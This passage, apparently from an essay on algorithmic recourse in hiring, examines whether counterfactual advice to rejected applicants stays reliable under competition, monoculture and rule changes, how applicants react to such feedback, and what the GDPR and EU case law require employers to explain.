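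Advice that asks for the smallest change is the most likely to stop working, because it brings applicants only up to the old cutoff. Most methods look for this kind of change. If the three rejected applicants could raise their scores by any amount, they would all return with exactly 19. They and one newcomer would then compete for the one place left after applicants with scores of 24, 23, 22 and 20 took theirs, and each would have a 25% chance in a random draw. The problem remains even though few people follow such advice. Suppose 200 of the 9,500 applicants whom the ICO's example company turned down came back with exactly last year's cutoff score. If the new field were as strong as the old one, 500 newcomers would score at least that much and fill nearly all of the 500 interviews.

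### Simulations over many rounds

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds. Each simulation began with 100 applicants and offered ten places per round. Successful applicants left, while the rest received advice, calculated with the method of Ustun and colleagues, and applied again in the next round alongside 8 to 12 newcomers. Some applicants made exactly the recommended changes, while others fell short or overshot.

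Their measure, recourse reliability, is the share of people who reached the previous cutoff, and so expected a place, who actually got one:

reliability = (people who reached the old cutoff and got a place) / (people who reached the old cutoff)

Only people who have applied before count towards reliability. In the example, three of them reached the old cutoff of 19 and two got places, so reliability is two-thirds. The cutoff stays the same only if the number of people who reach it, including new applicants, equals the number of places. In the example, eight people reached it for five places, so the cutoff rose.

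When simulated people followed the advice exactly, it tended to become less reliable over time in every setting. Its reliability came close to zero where about half or more of them acted on the advice in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. The cutoff hardly moved in these runs, but so many people reached the same score that they had to compete for the few places left at it. When people fell short of the advice or overshot it, the cutoff moved. It drifted down when there were fewer newcomers than places, so the advice worked but people did more than they needed to. Across all the simulations, the cutoff was rarely stable.

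The applicants in these simulations are artificial, each with only two randomly drawn features. They also face far less competition than real job applicants, with roughly one newcomer for each place, compared with 20 applicants for every interview at the ICO's company.

### Aiming above the old cutoff

The obvious remedy is to aim for a higher score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) trained a program by trial and error to choose the score that rejected people should aim for. A second program then worked out the easiest way to reach it. Their simulation is more lifelike in some respects. Some features are harder to change than others, and people can wait before they reapply. They may also give up, especially after repeated failures or if the target is far away.

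When the simulated advice aimed at the latest cutoff, reliability was only about 0.4. Adding a fixed margin raised reliability, but fewer people managed to follow the advice. The trained program balanced the two better because it adjusted the target to how people were behaving.

Ceccon and colleagues also specify how long each recommendation remains valid. An applicant who needs two years to gain experience gets little from advice that holds for one round. But a longer guarantee requires the applicant to meet a higher target. With reliability held at about 0.95, the share of people who could carry out the advice fell as the guarantee grew from one round to five. They suggest basing the period on how long the changes usually take.

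Their program makes advice reliable largely by making it hard to follow. They say that only some of the candidates should be able to reach the target, so that those who do can count on acceptance. This is unavoidable when there are few places. Even if the ICO's company gave all 500 interviews to people it had turned down the year before, it could interview only about 5% of the 9,500. If the advice were easy enough for most of them to follow, and they did, most would still not get an interview.

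An employer could get a rough version of a safe target from its own records, without training anything. Suppose the lowest successful scores in its last ten rounds were 17, 18, 19, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21 and 23. With the costs used earlier, including £100 for each month of waiting, the applicant's options look like this:

| Change | New score | Cost | Past rounds in which the score was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
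| None | 16 | £0 | 0 of 10 |
| One more skill | 20 | £700 | 7 of 10 |
| Certificate | 21 | £1,100 | 9 of 10 |
| Skill and certificate | 25 | £1,800 | 10 of 10 |

The skill was the best choice when the cutoff stayed at 19. When the cutoff varies, the certificate costs £400 more but succeeds in two more rounds out of ten, and many people would pay that. These figures would overestimate applicants' chances once the employer began sending such letters, because the old cutoffs come from years when nobody was following its advice.

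### Choosing who gets advice

Jabbari also uses the program to select who should receive advice. The paper models a single round in which the scoring rule is fixed and the cutoff moves so that the same share of people passes before and after. Those who passed the first time stay in the competition, which has the same effect as replacing them with equally strong newcomers. The model limits each person's effort, measured as the distance between their old and new features. The program balances the average effort against the share of rejected people who then pass.

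Jabbari tested this on two datasets about income, two about credit and two artificial ones, none of them about hiring. Advice aimed at the old cutoff took effort to follow and was barely better than doing nothing, as with the 200 returning applicants. Giving everyone the same higher target was often the way to reach a low or moderate success rate with the least effort. Personal targets reached the highest success rates but took more effort.

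In one setting with income data, increasing the effort budget from 0.25 to 1.5 raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.4%. Average effort rose about 22-fold, and at the larger budget, giving everyone the same target worked about as well for little more than half the effort. Success also depends on how many places there are. On one artificial dataset, it rose from 7.1% to 26.3% when the share of people who could pass went from 20% to 60%. The company in the ICO's example interviews 5%, well below any share Jabbari tested.

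Withholding advice from some people can prevent a lot of wasted effort. In a test on artificial data, the success rate was 13.9% when the program chose who received advice. Advising everyone who could reach their target raised the rate only to 14.4% and increased the average effort by half. An employer might reasonably conclude that it should send advice only to the people with the best chances.

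The program has to choose whom to advise. In a test on income data, it offered advice to 83.9% of the eligible men and 66.7% of the eligible women, counting people as eligible if they could reach the old cutoff within the budget. Compared with no advice, the men's success rate rose by about 23 percentage points and the women's by about 11. The program's goal did not include treating the sexes alike, and an employer that copied it could face a discrimination complaint.

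### Advice to 92,000 job seekers

No real person acted on any advice in these studies. The closest field evidence comes from *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment with all of Denmark's roughly 92,000 recipients of unemployment benefit. The public employment service's website showed some of them the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, showed others further occupations that might suit them, and showed a third group both. The researchers varied by region the share of people who got advice.

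Where fewer than half of the job seekers received advice, those who did worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more over the following year than those who didn't. Recipients did no better than people without advice where more than three-quarters received it. Their applications show that this was because people with similar profiles had received similar suggestions and ended up competing with each other. People without advice lost nothing and may have gained a little.

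Altmann and colleagues studied advice about where to apply, not what to learn, so their study does not test counterfactual explanations. Unlike redirecting an application, learning a skill can also make people more productive. Still, good advice stopped helping once nearly everyone had it. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to the people it helps most and keeping the programme small.

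### Taking the advice to another employer

If the applicant applies elsewhere, whether the change helps depends on the other employer's rule. Suppose a second firm gives three points for each year of experience, three for each skill and nothing for the certificate, with a cutoff of 21. The applicant has 18 points there. One more skill would get them through at both firms, while the certificate would add nothing at the second. For someone applying to both, the skill is the better choice, although the certificate is safer if the first firm's cutoff changes.

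*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2026) models many applicants and many decision makers at once. Each person has an easiest route to acceptance, but those routes may lead too many people to the same decision maker. In a test on credit data with 200 people, 15 lenders and enough places in total for everyone, the best possible allocation achieved 84% of the benefit that people would have had if each could take their easiest route. Moving places between lenders closed the gap. However, the model needs a central planner who knows how much effort each route would take each person and can assign people to places. Rival employers have no such planner and won't transfer vacancies to each other. A public employment service could at least direct applicants to different employers.

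Employers that buy their screening from the same vendor may use similar or identical rules, which researchers call an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers, all scored by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure qualities such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. Applications that score 0.5 or more are usually recommended, and the other 42% are unlikely to reach a human.

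Forty-two of the models served more than one employer. Someone who fails at one of those employers gets an identical score at the next, and what would have changed one decision would have changed both. Few people had actually applied to two employers with the same model. Far more had met different models built on the same games, and their results still went together. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four. If each position had independently turned down the average 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten, where independent decisions at the average rate would have produced about one in 6,000. (People who apply to ten jobs may pick harder ones, but Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rate of each position and still found an excess.)

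Some people may have been weaker candidates everywhere, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of quality to check this. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline and others sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and rejections by different firms looked independent. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because Kline and others deliberately made their CVs equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every firm to reject.

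The vendor's models also affected racial groups differently. Under US guidelines, a selection method shows adverse impact if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs, 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants passed, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. Most applicants had not stated their race, so the true numbers are uncertain, and Bommasani and colleagues think they are higher.

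### Why portable advice is a mixed good

When several employers screen with the same model, an applicant who makes the suggested change, such as taking a course, can pass at all of them, so the effort isn't lost if the first employer has filled the job. An applicant who can't make the change is rejected by all of them. Under separate rules, that applicant might have passed elsewhere without changing anything, as many people do.

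Bommasani and colleagues tested how much variety was left by having pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 models. No one passed fewer than 52. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also assumed that people applied more widely than they had, but only to jobs that similar applicants had chosen. Under that assumption, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Advice to apply to more places is therefore useful here, and following it requires no new skill.

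Advice for improving a pymetrics score would be less useful, because the inputs are details of how someone played a game. Pymetrics also reuses the results of twelve of its games for 330 days. During that time, an applicant who learned what to do differently could not use that knowledge to improve those results for any employer on the platform.

With the fixed pass mark of 0.5, applicants would at least not face a moving cutoff. If the model stays the same, a score that passes in March also passes in June, however many other people improve. Recommended applicants would still have to compete later, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and the employer would have to choose its interviewees from perhaps 1,400 recommended applicants.

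If employers with movable cutoffs use the same rule, the Danish problem could spread to all of them. Applicants would all learn the skill that rule rewards, and the cutoff would rise at every firm. If the employers used different rules, the advice would lead applicants to make different changes.

Theorists disagree about how much harm monoculture does overall. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models several firms that use the same algorithm on one pool of applicants, and warns of inefficient and uniform outcomes unless firms take each other into account when planning interviews. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in markets that fit its model, the overall welfare loss is not a grave risk. Both papers assess the effects on the market as a whole, which can fill its jobs quite efficiently even when every firm rejects the same person.

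The pymetrics data end in 2022, and the screening market has changed since. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note, in a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that developers are building new tools on language models and agents. Rival products may run on the same underlying model (Talenteria's runs on OpenAI's), so employers that use different vendors could still judge applicants in the same way. It is less clear whether advice would carry over between them, because each product adds its own instructions and criteria.

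### When the rule or the vacancy changes

So far the scoring rule has stayed fixed, but employers also revise their rules. Suppose the employer with the points rule lowers one of its weights and keeps the cutoff at 19. The applicant's two cheapest changes do not survive equally well:

| Revision | Score with one more skill | Score with the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 21 |
| A skill earns 3 points, not 4 | 17 | 19 |
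| A year earns 1.5 points, not 2 | 18 | 19 |
| The certificate earns 4 points, not 5 | 20 | 20 |

The certificate passes in every case, and the skill fails in two of the three revisions. Computer scientists have built this kind of check into the search for advice, listing the revisions that seem plausible and looking for the change that takes the least effort and still passes under the worst of them. Fonseca and colleagues' survey of this work cites a theoretical result by Rawal and others that there is a trade-off between low effort and robustness, and the table shows a small example of it. These methods protect only against the revisions on the list, and most ignore competition. Ceccon and colleagues do model competition, but leave changes to the scoring model as a possible extension.

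In hiring, the job usually changes too. A refused borrower can ask the same bank for the same loan, but a rejected applicant normally can't reapply for the same post, because somebody now has it, and the next advert may be for a slightly different one. The points rule counts skills the advert requires. If the new advert drops the skill the applicant has just learned, they are back at 16 points, and if it also drops one of the two they already had, they have 12. Experience and the certificate keep their points whatever the advert asks for. Advice is most likely to last at large employers that recruit for the same graduate scheme every year.

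### What an honest letter can promise

The safest letter describes only the past: "You scored 16, and the lowest successful score was 19. With the certificate, you would have reached the interview stage if every other application had been the same. We can't say what score the next round will need." An employer with a fixed rule can write this from the rule and the old scores alone. Later events can't make it false, but the applicant may still read it as advice, so the letter needs the last sentence.

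A letter can also give the odds of success. Fonseca and colleagues propose telling people that if they make certain changes by a certain date, they have a given percentage chance of succeeding. The employer would need to know how many newcomers to expect, how many people reapply and how much they usually improve. Fonseca and colleagues think organisations can easily measure all of this. That may be true of a large graduate scheme, but it is doubtful for a firm that hires for a post once in five years. If a language model does the scoring, the odds must also allow for random variation in its scores. An employer with fewer records could instead report past results, such as "A score of 21 would have been enough in nine of our last ten rounds."

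The strongest letter sets a target, with a margin and an expiry date: "If you reach 21 points within the next two years, we will interview you for the next post of this kind." The employer has to reserve interviews to guarantee this, because no forecast can. If 2% of the 9,500 people rejected by the company in the ICO's example came back with the required score, it would have to give them 190 of its 500 interviews. At 5%, it would have to give them 475. The company would have to set a target that few people could reach, or offer the guarantee to only some rejected applicants and explain how it chose them.

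An employer that will not reserve places and has kept no record of past cutoffs can honestly send only a letter saying what would have changed the past decision. The applicant would have to decide whether to spend £900 on the certificate without knowing how likely it is to help next time.

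## What feedback does for rejected applicants

In the cautious letter, the employer tells the applicant that the certificate would have been enough last time and that nobody knows what the next round will require. The argument's sixth premise is that this letter helps the applicant more than a polite message without reasons or no reply. It might help them find work sooner, or only make the rejection easier to accept. Researchers have studied the second effect much more than the first, often by asking people to imagine being rejected.

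### What applicants ask for

For *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022) surveyed members of FlexCareers, an Australian job site that specialises in flexible work. They e-mailed nearly 13,000 members who had applied for a job there in the past year, but only 141, about 1%, completed the survey. Respondents weren't paid, so people who were angry about being ignored had more reason than others to reply. Two in five respondents were unemployed, and close to half had more than 20 years of experience. The survey didn't record age or sex, so it's unclear how well the respondents represent the site's members, let alone Australian job seekers.

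Of these respondents, 29% said an employer had explained a rejection. Among the others, 74 described how they felt about getting no explanation, and 60 of the descriptions were negative. One person wrote, "Discarded. Treated like number." Just over 40% of respondents would not apply again to an employer that had given them no explanation.

Olckers and colleagues then asked an open question about what an explanation should contain. Of the 130 people who answered, 53% wanted to know why they had failed and 27% wanted to know how to improve. Thirteen asked for the truth, honesty or the "real reason". One wanted employers to admit when an applicant's salary expectations were too high, and not to use the word "overqualified" to hide concerns about age.

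The results look different when people had to pick one item from a list of seven. 39% chose how their profile would need to change, 26% chose the main factors the employer had used, and 24% chose the characteristics of the successful applicants. But the list had no item for "why you were rejected", so people who mainly wanted a reason had to choose the nearest substitute. The second and third most popular items together drew 50%. Counterfactual advice was the most popular single item, but the survey doesn't show that applicants would accept it in place of a reason.

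### Advice or understanding

Philosophers disagree about which of the two an explanation should provide first. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano defended recourse in 2020 by arguing that people plan their lives, and that large plans depend on smaller ones. Someone who wants to enter a profession has to choose between taking a course and staying in their current job, and can only choose sensibly if they know which steps will work. On this view, recourse matters because it gives people the power to reverse decisions in a range of possible situations. A letter about last year's cutoff gives an applicant only part of that power.

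Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue for an understanding-first view of explanations over a recourse-first view. In their example, a bank's software refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Only the second explanation offers recourse, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. It also makes the refusal look like the applicant's problem to solve, when the bank may need to change its use of age.

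They compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer ignored the safety rules. A landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had put fountains along the walls instead of furniture. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but it would be an absurd answer to their question.

The same could happen in hiring. Suppose the points rule also gave ten points for a degree from one particular university, with the cutoff still at 19. The applicant with 16 points would still pass with the certificate, so the employer could recommend the certificate without mentioning the university. An applicant who knew about the ten points might apply to a firm without such a preference. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that people can plan better if they know which possibilities are closed to them. If so, understanding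 also serves the purpose for which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value recourse.

It is hard to say what the main reason for a rejection was. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh distinguish core from peripheral causes. A ripe apple falls because its stem weakens and the Earth attracts it, and the moon's pull hardly matters. The original points rule has no obvious core. Experience supplied half of the applicant's points, but the certificate is worth more than any other single item. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer no method for finding the core reasons in a model, and accept that counterfactuals may turn out to be the wrong tool for this.

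When a rule is this short, the employer can avoid the dispute by printing all of it. The applicant can then see why they failed and work out every change that would have been enough. When a model has 200 features, someone has to choose what to tell the applicant. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend always giving the core reason and, if the actionable advice differs from it, adding that advice separately as a recommendation. Like Hinns and colleagues, they want the method fixed in advance.

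### Fairer, but more painful

Psychologists have compared different kinds of rejection message for decades. In the first of two studies in *Explanations for selection decisions* (1999), Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett gave students scenarios that varied the decision, the information in the explanation and how sensitively it was worded. Some explanations justified the decision, while others described the procedure or gave personal information. The researchers measured how fair the process seemed to the students and how they saw themselves and the organisation. *The impact of selection encounters on applicants* (Schinkel, van Dierendonck and Anderson, 2004) also tested feedback after a rejection. Summarising both papers, Olckers and colleagues report that telling rejected applicants how their test scores compared with those of successful applicants made the process seem fairer but damaged their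 view of themselves.

Later studies had similar results. *Applicant reactions to rejection* (Schinkel, van Dierendonck and colleagues, 2011) reports two studies, and in one of them feedback on performance lowered the well-being of rejected people. *Selection Fairness and Outcomes* (Schinkel, van Vianen and van Dierendonck, 2013), a field study, found that people who were hired felt best when they thought the outcome was fair, while rejected people felt best when they thought it was unfair. A likely reason is that rejected people can then blame the employer instead of themselves, and a convincing explanation takes away that comfort.

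Employers have more to gain from feedback than applicants do. In the same field study, rejected applicants found the organisation more attractive when they considered its procedure fair. In *Watch What You Say*, Walker draws on earlier work, including a 2009 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Truxillo and others, and concludes that specific, sensitively worded information makes applicants see the process as fairer and so think better of the organisation. Feedback could therefore improve an employer's reputation even if it makes the applicant feel worse.

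An explanation can make a rejection seem fair without being useful to the applicant. *Improving Applicants' Reactions to Rejection Letters* (Gilliland, Groth and colleagues, 2001) reports two scenario studies and a field experiment that tested three kinds of explanation. One described the qualifications of the person who got the job, another defended the selection process, and the third attributed a hiring freeze to outside causes. The explanations about qualifications and the hiring freeze worked well. But an applicant can do nothing about a hiring freeze, and the successful person's qualifications don't show which change would have been enough to get the job.

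A counterfactual letter might hurt less than a test score, because it tells applicants about something they could get and doesn't compare them with other people. None of these experiments tested one. But the honest letter in the last section began with the applicant's 16 points and the lowest successful score of 19, which is close to the comparison that damaged people's view of themselves. An employer could leave out the scores unless the applicant asks for them. Few people are likely to miss them, since in the Australian survey the applicant's rank was one of four items that together drew only 11% of choices. Some applicants, though, would be glad to hear they missed by only three points.

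### Counterfactuals compared with other explanations

Two experiments on what to tell people after a refusal involved loans. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. One rejection letter gave no reason. Two named a weak point, either income or bank balance. The other two said, as advice, that the applicant would have a better chance with 10% more income or a 10% smaller loan.

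On a scale from 1 to 5, the average fairness rating was 2.08 when the letter gave no reason, 2.97 when it named a weak point and 3.29 when it gave advice. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving any reason. Langer and Valera concede that the advice contained more information about how the system worked, so people may have liked it because they understood more, not because they could act on it. Each participant saw all five letters, which probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be to an applicant who receives only one.

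Participants thought it would be easier to borrow less than to earn more, but the advice to borrow less made the bank less attractive to them. Langer and Valera suggest that people had imagined needing the full amount. The equivalent in hiring would be advice to apply for a more junior post, which is easy to follow and might well work but isn't what the applicant wanted.

*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations should recommend specific actions as well as give a counterfactual. In the study, 54 online workers acted as loan officers and ranked three messages to a customer in each of 15 cases. The first message gave only the counterfactual, such as the income needed for approval. The second added a specific action, and the third added a general kind of action. Participants ranked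 the message with the specific action first in 49% of cases, the one with the general action in 26% and the counterfactual alone in 25%.

The results were different for a customer who earned $30,000 and needed more than $42,000 for a loan. Many participants found it condescending or impolite to suggest changing jobs, finding a second job or getting a promotion. Nearly all advice to rejected job applicants is about their careers, so employers are likely to get this reaction more often than banks. Applicants may prefer "one more of the required skills" to "take an evening course", although the second is easier to act on. These findings may not fully apply to rejected applicants, because the participants were choosing what to send to somebody else and six of the 15 customers had got their loan.

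*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports the experiments closest to hiring. Participants acted as careers advisers to students who had failed to get internships. Each student had ratings in four skills, from zero to five stars, and needed at least three more stars to succeed. For each student, participants could choose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a three-semester timetable. They earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could apply sooner.

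The feedback took one of two forms. One was a counterfactual, which showed star ratings that would have been enough. The other was a list of three skills in order of importance. The software that produced the feedback knew nothing about the timetable. In some cases, following the counterfactual took three semesters although a different choice of courses would have taken two. The first two rows of this table come from one experiment and the last two from another:

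| Feedback | Plans that succeeded, all timetables | Average semesters when the timetable did not suit the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.90 |
| List of skills | 77.2% | 2.47 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.95 |
| List of skills | 72.3% | 2.36 |

Successful plans took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about nine in ten took three. People given a counterfactual tended to follow it exactly, while those given the list more often looked for courses that would fit the timetable. When the timetable suited the advice, people given a single counterfactual did slightly better than those given the list, averaging 2.00 semesters against 2.08. Two counterfactuals produced more successful plans than the list, and saved time if one of them suited the timetable. If neither did, most participants still followed one of them.

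This supports Barocas and colleagues' worry that the employer cannot see the applicant's circumstances. An applicant told only about the certificate may wait for a course that starts next autumn, even if a course in one of the skills starts next week. The finding also suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them, since 74% of participants in the first experiment preferred the counterfactual to the list.

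However, the experiment's design favoured the list. Participants could add a fourth course for free, so they could make up for vague feedback by doing more than necessary. A real applicant would have to pay for the extra course and, without it, might do too little, because a list doesn't show how large a change is needed.

The list ranked the skills by their weight in the scoring rule, so it was the same for everyone who applied for a given internship. An employer could print such a list in the job advert and add counterfactuals to its rejection letters. None of the three experiments tested the two together.

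Upadhyay and colleagues point out that their participants were not real applicants, and that the skills and scoring rule were much simpler than real ones. They argue that hidden circumstances would matter even more in real life, which seems right. Of the loan studies' findings, the preference for some reason over none probably carries over best, since the Australian survey and the research on rejection letters support it. The smaller advantage of advice over a plain reason is less certain to carry over. A refused borrower may go back to the same bank, but a rejected applicant usually applies elsewhere, where one firm's cutoff matters little and knowing what employers generally value may help more.

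### Whether feedback leads to a job

None of these experiments shows that feedback helps people find work. The field studies of rejection letters come closest, but they measure whether people apply again. Olckers and colleagues cite a field experiment by Cortini and others in which faster rejections made future applications more likely, but it varied only the timing and the greeting. Gilliland and colleagues also recorded whether people reapplied. Reapplication matters to employers, but an applicant who comes back with the same 16 points will fail again unless the cutoff has dropped. The Danish experiment measured employment and earnings, but its advice was about where to apply.

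An employer could test whether a counterfactual letter helps rejected applicants find work by sending it to a random half of them and the usual message to the rest, then asking both groups six months later whether they had found a job anywhere. With the 9,500 people whom the ICO's example company rejects without an interview, and if everyone replied, the test would reliably detect a difference of about three percentage points. It could still miss a real benefit. If one in ten people followed the advice, and it raised their chance of finding work by 20 points, the difference between the groups would be only two points.

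The test should also record how applicants feel, including those who follow the advice and fail again. Langer and Valera expect this group to react particularly badly.

### Who would pay

Applicants are reluctant to pay for explanations. When Olckers and colleagues asked how much people would pay for an ideal explanation of a past rejection, 44% said they would pay nothing, and only 25% would have paid more than 20 Australian dollars. Many respondents felt the work of applying already entitled them to an explanation. One called the idea of charging "idiotic". Another thought that a standard message was enough for a quick online application, but that an employer who sets written questions owes the applicant the main reason for the rejection. Charging would also exclude some of the people who need advice most, since many rejected applicants have no income.

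Employers would gain some goodwill, but a company with 10,000 applicants for 100 places may not mind if some of them never apply again.

Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, propose that advertisers should pay for explanations. In their example, a company tells a rejected applicant that they would have got an interview if their CV had included Python, a programming language. An advert for a Python course appears next to the explanation, in a space the course provider won in an automatic auction. The applicant gets a free explanation and a way to act on it, and the employer shares the revenue with the platform that runs the auction.

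Adverts shown to rejected applicants would earn employers little. Greene and colleagues estimate that Google, which receives about three million applications a year, could earn roughly $150,000 this way. They assume that 2.42% of rejected applicants would click on the advert and that each click would earn $2.04, which comes to about five cents per rejection. At that rate, the ICO's example company would earn less than $500 a year.

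Even small sums could affect which explanation people get. Greene and colleagues describe an applicant who could get an interview by learning Python or by taking an MBA at a top business school. If business schools bid more, the employer earns more by recommending the MBA, which takes the applicant far more time and money. Under the points rule, the employer could sell advertising next to "certificate" or "one more skill", but probably not next to "two more years of experience", which the applicant can get free in their current job.

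Greene and colleagues ran simulations on credit data, assuming that advertisers would pay ten times as much for some features as for others. Explanations that favoured the expensive features brought in 110% more revenue than neutral ones. Adding an expensive feature that the applicant didn't need to change brought in 151% more, and rejecting more people to create more space for adverts brought in 229% more. Combining the last two raised revenue about tenfold. These gains depend heavily on the assumed prices, and the simulation ignores what the lender would lose by refusing good customers.

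An employer that already rejects 99 in every 100 applicants has little to gain from rejecting more, but it can easily choose the more profitable explanation. Greene and colleagues also warn that some firms might advertise jobs that don't exist so they can show adverts to the people they reject. If advertisers pay, it is safest to fix the choice of explanation before any bidding starts and to show applicants the unsponsored options too.

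If the employer uses a fixed scoring rule, it hardly needs the five cents per applicant, because a program can work out the explanations at almost no cost. Explanations cost more when a language model scores the applicants, because a reliable explanation could take 500 readings of each CV. Five cents would cover that only if each reading cost no more than a hundredth of a cent.

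## What the law requires employers to explain

The argument's seventh premise is that the employer may lawfully tell the applicant what would have been enough, and can do so without being unfair to anyone. The legal claim is easier to defend. Legislators in Europe and some American states have worried more about employers explaining too little than too much, and have given some rejected applicants a right to ask for a fuller explanation. Employers mainly have to be careful with other applicants' data and, if they bought their software, with the vendor's secrets. It is less clear how much they must tell an applicant who asks, and whether "one more required skill would have been enough" would meet the legal requirement.

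### Rejections by software alone in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. A system that rejects everyone below 19 points and sends the rejection e-mails itself fits the second example.

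In practice the right works as a ban with exceptions. An employer may take such a decision only if it is necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places would probably rely on the first exception. In their guidelines, the EU data protection authorities accept that automatic sifting may be necessary when a business has tens of thousands of applicants and cannot practically find suitable ones without it. The employer must still let applicants obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

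Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, anyone subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. Employers must mention automated decisions when they collect people's data, but they don't have to include an explanation in every rejection letter.

### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a defence similar to one many employers would offer, that their software only produces scores and people make the decisions. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held and for the removal of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method,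 but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The court held that Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It found the term "decision" broad enough to cover calculating a score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Where a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself the automated decision, even though a bank formally refuses the loan.

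The court's main reason was that the applicant would otherwise get no explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it, because the bank generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Rejected job applicants can face the same problem when an employer buys its scores from a vendor. At the employers that used pymetrics, people who scored below the pass mark were unlikely to reach a human, so the score played much the same role as SCHUFA's.

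SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business and was therefore responsible for them under the GDPR, whereas screening vendors often work on the employer's instructions. The employer must then answer the applicant, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to supply the explanation. Without one, the employer would be unable to explain the score, as the bank was.

### When a recruiter takes part

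If a recruiter reads the application, weighs the score against other things and sometimes departs from it, the rejection is not based solely on automated processing. Article 22 then does not apply, and the employer probably does not have to explain the logic. Article 15(1)(h) requires that information "at least" for automated decisions, which could be read to cover other decisions too, but the CJEU has ruled only on automated ones. The applicant can still get a copy of their data under the general right of access. This should include the score of 16 and a record of four years, two skills and no certificate.

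The case is different when a recruiter approves every rejection without reading the applications. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one company sent to another, so it does not directly settle decisions made within a single firm. But the court considered how much the score determined the result, not who signed the letter. It named no percentage, but recruiters resemble the banks that used SCHUFA's scores if they overrule the software on two rejections in a hundred, and not if they overrule it on thirty.

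Ranking tools are harder to classify. Suppose a recruiter reads down a ranked list and stops at the thirtieth name. The recruiter chose where to stop, but the software alone ranked the next applicant thirty-first, and nobody read that application. That applicant has a decent argument that the ranking was the decision. An applicant whose application nobody read would then have the strongest claim to an explanation, while one whom a recruiter rejected on a hunch would have none. Wachter and colleagues wanted both to get explanations.

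Employers therefore have a reason to add a human who does very little. Privacy Track, a firm that sells privacy software, asks in its blog post *Automated Recruitment* who really decides when a recruiter can reject a candidate in one click but rarely has a reason to disagree with the algorithm. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national data protection authorities cooperate, announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will concern automated decisions in recruitment. The authorities that choose to join will look at automated candidate screening tools, and specifically at the right not to be subject to automated decisions and the related right of access. The ICO's finding that some employers wrongly class their tools as only supporting human decisions suggests that the EU authorities will find similar cases.

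### Whether a counterfactual is enough

Lawyers disagreed for several years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, until the CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal.

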